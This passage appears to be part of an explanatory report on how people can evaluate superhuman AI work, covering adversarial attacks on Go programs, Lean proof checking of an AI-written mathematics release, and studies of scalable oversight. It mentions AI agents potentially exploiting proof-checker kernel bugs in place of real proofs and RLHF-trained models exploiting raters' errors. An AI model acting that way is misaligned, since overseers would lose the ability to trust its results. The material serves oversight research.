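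One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, studied records of these games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, once after giving it a nine-stone head start. The paper calls Pelrine a Go expert, so this doesn't show that a beginner could do the same. But other people have since used similar attacks to beat several top programs, though all of these people are far weaker than the programs at ordinary Go.

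This is a better precedent for evaluators than the rise in opening quality, because people learned to recognise and exploit a serious error by the AI. They could do this without assistance, and it also worked against programs that the attacker hadn't trained against. But they learned it only after a computer search had found the error. Professionals and enthusiasts had been using KataGo since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited it.

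Fixing the weakness has proved difficult. KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, which made it resistant to the original attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others against newly trained attackers. In these tests, the defending programs examined about 65,000 possibilities per move:

| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
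|---|---|
| Adding ring positions to KataGo's training | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attacks | 42% |
| Using a different kind of neural network | 78% |

The first two defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds of training, the defended program almost always beat the earlier attackers when it had time to search. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, won 81% of games when that program examined only 512 possibilities per move. The attacker won only 4% when the program examined 4,096. The program with the different network was weaker than KataGo, though it reached about the level of top professionals when given enough time.

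Most of the effective new attacks also used rings, with variations that people handle about equally well. A human expert could reproduce several of them. Tseng and colleagues note that even amateurs easily learn to recognise the shape that the programs keep misjudging. A system that is superhuman on average can therefore still have faults that a person could understand. But knowing one such fault doesn't help a person grade the rest of the system's moves.

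### Why games are favourable

Go and chess meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for building expertise better than most fields do. The rules never change, every game has a clear result, and a program can grade any move within seconds, so a chess player can find every serious mistake the same evening. Endoscopists get less reliable feedback because they may never learn about a growth they missed.

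Chess is also easy to practice. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) describes Lichess, a free website where people play more than 90 million chess games a month and can have Stockfish review them. A player can return to the position where they went wrong and try again as often as they like, at no risk to anyone.

Training also rewarded programs such as AlphaZero and KataGo for winning games, not for convincing players that their moves were good. By contrast, someone who learns from a language model trained on human approval might pick up its persuasive mistakes along with its insights.

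Game programs may soon lose some of this advantage as they become easier to understand. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) finds that the sequences of moves that chess programs recommend are often too complex for most players, especially non-experts, to follow. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that models can now explain their moves in English, which could help people learn faster. A fluent explanation could still be wrong, but a chess player can test it by playing the suggested moves against a strong program.

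## Mathematicians and safety researchers judging AI research

A chess player can test a program's advice by trying the moves against a strong opponent. Mathematicians can test part of their work more strictly, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. They increasingly need this help, since AI can now produce proofs faster than experts can read them. Safety researchers also have more and more AI-written research to judge, but no program can determine which of it is worth doing.

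### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Within three days, OpenAI also revised 14 more to repair proofs, correct statements, clarify assumptions and fix an outdated citation, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (金融界, 2026).

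We can't tell from these 17 manuscripts how many errors the release contains, because nobody could have read it all in that time. One person spending two working days on each manuscript in the release would need about six years, and would have to be an expert in geometry, algebra, computer science and several other fields. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reported that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

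According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, about 45% of the papers came with code for a proof checker called Lean. None of the three withdrawn papers included Lean code.

### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Here is a short proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

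```
theorem sum_of_evens (m n a b : Nat)
    (hm : m = 2 * a) (hn : n = 2 * b) :
    m + n = 2 * (a + b) := by
  rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first three lines are the statement. If *m* is twice *a* and *n* is twice *b*, then *m* + *n* is twice *a* + *b*. The last line is the proof, which gives Lean three instructions:

1. Replace *m* with 2*a*.
2. Replace *n* with 2*b*.
3. Multiply out the bracket.

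Both sides of the equation are now 2*a* + 2*b*, so Lean accepts the proof. If the author had typed *a* − *b* in the bracket, the two sides wouldn't match and Lean would report an error.

Lean expands these instructions into a complete derivation. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and the definitions and theorems it has already checked. RLHF may teach a model to write arguments that people find hard to fault, but the result of the kernel's check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it looks.

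In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator de Moura (2026) acknowledged that the kernel can itself have bugs and that AI agents have become very good at finding them. The main protection is to check important proofs with several kernels written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Lean now comes with four extra kernels. Anthropic's Claude, closely supervised by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner, wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved that its checking method is sound.

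In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and people rushed to check it with the new con-leche kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) wrote that some people had feared AI agents would exploit a kernel bug instead of finding a real proof. He had not seen an agent do this without being asked.

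### What the checker leaves to people

Once Lean has accepted a proof, people no longer have to judge whether it is valid, only whether the theorem stated in Lean matches the one in the paper.

Fermat's Last Theorem provides a simple example. It holds that two positive cubes never add up to another cube, and that the same is true of all higher powers. A careless author might write it in Lean like this:

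```
∀ x y z k : ℕ, k > 2 → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
```

In words, for all natural numbers *x*, *y*, *z* and *k*, if *k* is greater than 2, then *x*ᵏ + *y*ᵏ is not equal to *z*ᵏ. Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody can prove a false statement, so someone would probably notice this mistake. Writing a true statement that is easier to prove than the intended one is worse. If the author had excluded zero but typed *k* = 3 instead of *k* > 2, Lean would accept a proof of only the *k* = 3 case, which mathematicians settled centuries ago.

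OpenAI's release shows why readers need to look for such gaps. Xena estimates that for around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who only looked for the words "checked in Lean" could have been misled.

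A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare the informal and formal versions of a theorem easily, but this is harder when the formal version depends on a huge number of definitions. Human experts have carefully checked the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's standard library, but Mathlib doesn't cover all of mathematics. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. To be sure that Axiom proved the right theorem, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the most complicated ones. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. That reasoning is sensible, but it doesn't give anyone an understanding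 of what the computer has proved.

Even running the checker can be difficult. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it produced 13 million lines of code. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, and he could check the proof only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

Mathematicians also can't use Lean to judge whether a theorem is important, what it explains or which problem to work on next. They disagree about how much AI-written mathematics they want. 金融界 reported that one group of professional mathematicians objected that nobody had asked for the 722 papers, and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) were more optimistic about AI in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, but warned that rushing to translate the whole subject into Lean could do lasting damage.

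### Ten hours of Lean

A modest amount of training may be enough to compare Lean statements with the originals. The mathematician Mitchell Taylor took a Lean course in autumn 2025 and says he was probably the worst student. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) reports that about 10 hours of classes later enabled him to check confidently that AI had translated his own papers into Lean correctly. He and a colleague started in February 2026 and had two of their joint papers in Lean within about a month. More than a dozen other mathematicians in his field have since done the same.

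This is one person's account of his own ability, and Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Taylor was also checking his own theorems, so he knew exactly what each statement was supposed to mean. He might find it much harder to spot a missing condition in a stranger's paper, or in one of OpenAI's manuscripts from another field.

Even if he is right, the course mostly changed his task. It taught him to compare two versions of a theorem, and there is no reason to expect that he got better at finding mistakes in an ordinary proof without Lean, so his unassisted accuracy as a judge of proofs may not have improved at all. The course is partly a case of an organisation giving its evaluators a tool, though people need some training before they can use Lean safely.

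Changing the task can still help far more than getting slightly better at the old one. Training someone to read proofs more carefully might help them find a few more errors in a 100-page argument, but Lean finds every invalid step and leaves them with perhaps a page of definitions and statements to read. Taylor also uses finished Lean proofs as checkpoints. A long paper in his field often has five or six largely separate parts, and once the computer has checked one, he can take more risks with the others.

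Writing Lean by hand may develop judgment in a way that checking AI-written Lean doesn't. Taylor thinks formalising a theorem to Mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of it, because the author has to find the best way to state it and the most efficient way to prove it. He lets AI do the whole job when he only wants to know whether a theorem is correct. Similarly, the programmers who learned Trio understood little of the code if the AI had written all of it.

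Researchers could easily test whether the training works by giving mathematicians pairs of statements, one in ordinary language and one in Lean, with subtle mismatches planted in some pairs. Half the mathematicians would take a course first. The researchers should report both how many mismatches people catch and how often they reject correct translations, with separate results for papers inside and outside their own fields.

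### Judging safety research without a checker

Some AI safety research also has results that are easy to check. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, by the pseudonymous researcher frmsaul (2026), gives the example of making a model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around its safeguards. Anyone can measure how often jailbreaks succeed before and after the change. But people still have to decide which numbers are worth improving, and some important questions have no number to improve, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

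To find out whether AI could help with such decisions, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well models predict which research proposals experienced safety researchers prefer. They made the test as follows:

1. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, based mainly on real proposals from an Anthropic fellowship.
2. They recruited 10 safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. Four of them read the proposals for each question and scored each proposal from 1 to 5.
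3. The four split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and then each person could revise their scores and state how confident they were.
4. The team kept pairs of proposals if one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. To prevent a few proposals from dominating the test, none could appear in more than ten pairs.

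This left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals. The correct answer for each pair was whichever proposal the confident researcher had scored higher.

The team estimated human performance by comparing these answers with scores from the two researchers in the other discussion group. The researchers' scores matched the answers 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and the lowest-scoring model matched them about 41% of the time.

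Fable 5's score is barely distinguishable from guessing. With 19 models compared, the best could easily reach 60% by luck. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time, which suggests some of its success was real. Models also tended to reward proposals for answering the original question, although Baig and colleagues told them not to focus on that. When the question was hidden, models did 17 points better on pairs of proposals that shared a question, though there were only 18 such pairs.

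### Whether discussion made the researchers better

The researchers' 77% applies to pairs on which at least one of them saw a clear difference. They agreed much less often before the team selected those pairs. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the other discussion group:

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
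|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

In the study by Baig and colleagues, overall agreement fell slightly after discussion, from 53% to 49%, and both figures are about what coin flips would produce. Agreement among strongly confident researchers rose from 59% to 68%, but there were only about 70 comparisons at each stage, so this could be chance. Baig and colleagues emphasise a rise from 53% to 68%, which compares all judgments before discussion with only the strongly confident ones after it. Most of that rise came from choosing which judgments to keep, so it is better evidence for selection than for training.

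In 17% of the disagreements in the recorded discussions, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time, or training through a course of reading, could resolve many of these disagreements. The researchers had only about six minutes to read and score each proposal, and four more to discuss it.

Other disagreements would be harder to remove. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. They could learn who was right only by running the research, and in some cases only by waiting for future AI systems. In another 21%, they disagreed about how much weight to give importance, novelty and the chance of success. Training could make everyone weigh these the same way, which would raise agreement without necessarily improving anyone's judgment.

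### What agreement with experts can show

Baig and colleagues used agreement because nobody knows which proposals are best. Agreement is a reasonable measure of whether a model could give feedback in place of a particular group of researchers, but a much weaker measure of whether the model or the researchers are right.

Suppose every pair has a right answer and each researcher finds it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

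**Agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²**

If they agree 77% of the time and are usually right, *q* is about 87%. If they agree only 53% of the time, *q* is about 62%. So agreement can look close to random even when each person has some useful judgment.

The calculation depends on their errors being independent. Ten people who work at neighbouring organisations and read the same papers may share mistaken beliefs, so they could all agree about a proposal and be wrong. A high score would then show only that a model had learned the same mistakes.

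Agreement also can't identify a judge who is better than the experts. If researchers are right 87% of the time, a model that is always right would score only 87% for agreement with them. Training a model to maximise this score would teach it to imitate the experts' errors, much as RLHF can teach a model to exploit its raters' errors.

Researchers can sometimes wait for a project's results and score judges against them. Baig and colleagues note that other teams have measured judgment of research ideas by later citations, publication or experimental results. Experimental results could also give people the clear feedback they need to learn. For example, researchers could predict which of several quick experiments will succeed, then find out a week later. However, people who get good at choosing quick experiments may not be any better at choosing work whose value will become clear only in ten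 years, or never.

### More work than people can check

Better judgment helps little when new work arrives faster than people can review it. Suppose a reviewer can check five AI-written papers a month and receives 20. A course that raises their accuracy from 70% to 90% gives them one more correct verdict a month, but 15 papers still go unread. If the course also makes them more careful, and they slow down to four papers a month, their correct verdicts rise only from 3.5 to 3.6. Such a reviewer might benefit more from learning which papers to read, or from a tool such as Lean that replaces most of the reading.

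### Specialists who only rule answers out

An organisation can also redesign the question so that people need only the expertise they already have. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* shows how to measure an AI's accuracy on questions that no single specialist can answer.

Suppose an AI has to choose among four possible causes of a patient's symptoms, each belonging to a different branch of medicine. For each patient, the organisation picks one of the four specialists at random and asks whether the cause in their field is the right one. If the specialist says yes, the organisation knows the right answer, but if they say no, it knows only that one option is wrong.

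Suppose the organisation collects 100 of these "no" answers, and in 10 of them the specialist has ruled out the very cause that the AI chose. The AI has clearly made at least 10 mistakes, but it has probably made more. Each of its wrong answers is one of three wrong options, and the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of the three. A "no" therefore exposes only about a third of the AI's mistakes. Ten exposed mistakes suggest about 30 in total, which makes the AI's accuracy about 70%. The general formula is:

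**Estimated accuracy = (*K* − 1) × *q* − (*K* − 2)**

Here *K* is the number of options and *q* is the share of "no" answers in which the AI had avoided the option the specialist ruled out. In the example, the formula gives 3 × 0.90 − 2 = 0.70.

The price is precision. With 100 "no" answers, the estimate has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, compared with 9 points for 100 fully answered questions. To get the same precision, an organisation needs this many "no" answers for every full answer:

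**1 + (*K* − 2) ÷ the AI's accuracy**

When each question has four options and the AI is right 70% of the time, about 386 "no" answers give as precise an estimate of its accuracy as 100 full answers. With ten options, it takes more than 1,200. The specialists' "yes" answers partly offset this. In a set of 400 four-option questions, about 100 would get a "yes", and combining those with the 300 "no" answers would reduce the margin of error to about 7 percentage points.

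The estimate is also sensitive to the specialists' mistakes. Suppose the specialist for the right answer wrongly rejects it 10% of the time. Out of 400 questions, about 100 go to that specialist, so about ten of the 310 "no" answers are false rejections. The AI had chosen seven of those ten right answers, so it appears to have made seven extra mistakes, and the estimate falls from 70% to about 64%. Training could help, but each specialist would only have to get better at recognising cases in their own field. Skills would not need to transfer from one field to another, which few of the experiments on training have shown.

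An organisation that wants to check only one AI could take the simpler approach of asking the specialist in the field of the AI's chosen answer whether that answer is right. If specialists are reliable, this would catch every mistake. Random assignment is more useful for building a test in advance, because the organisation can reuse the labels for many AI systems and specialists can give their verdicts before any AI has answered. Giving verdicts first protects specialists from the over-reliance that affected doctors and fact-checkers who saw an AI's verdict.

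The method also needs a fixed list of options, exactly one of which is correct, and a specialist for each. Medical diagnosis can sometimes fit this pattern, but a new theorem or a research proposal doesn't. Baig and colleagues recommend a looser version, in which researchers judge proposals only within their narrower areas of expertise. A statistician could reject a proposal because its sample is too small, and a security expert could reject one because the attack it studies no longer works. But a proposal could pass every specialist's review and still be a waste of time, and someone would have to judge that across all their fields.
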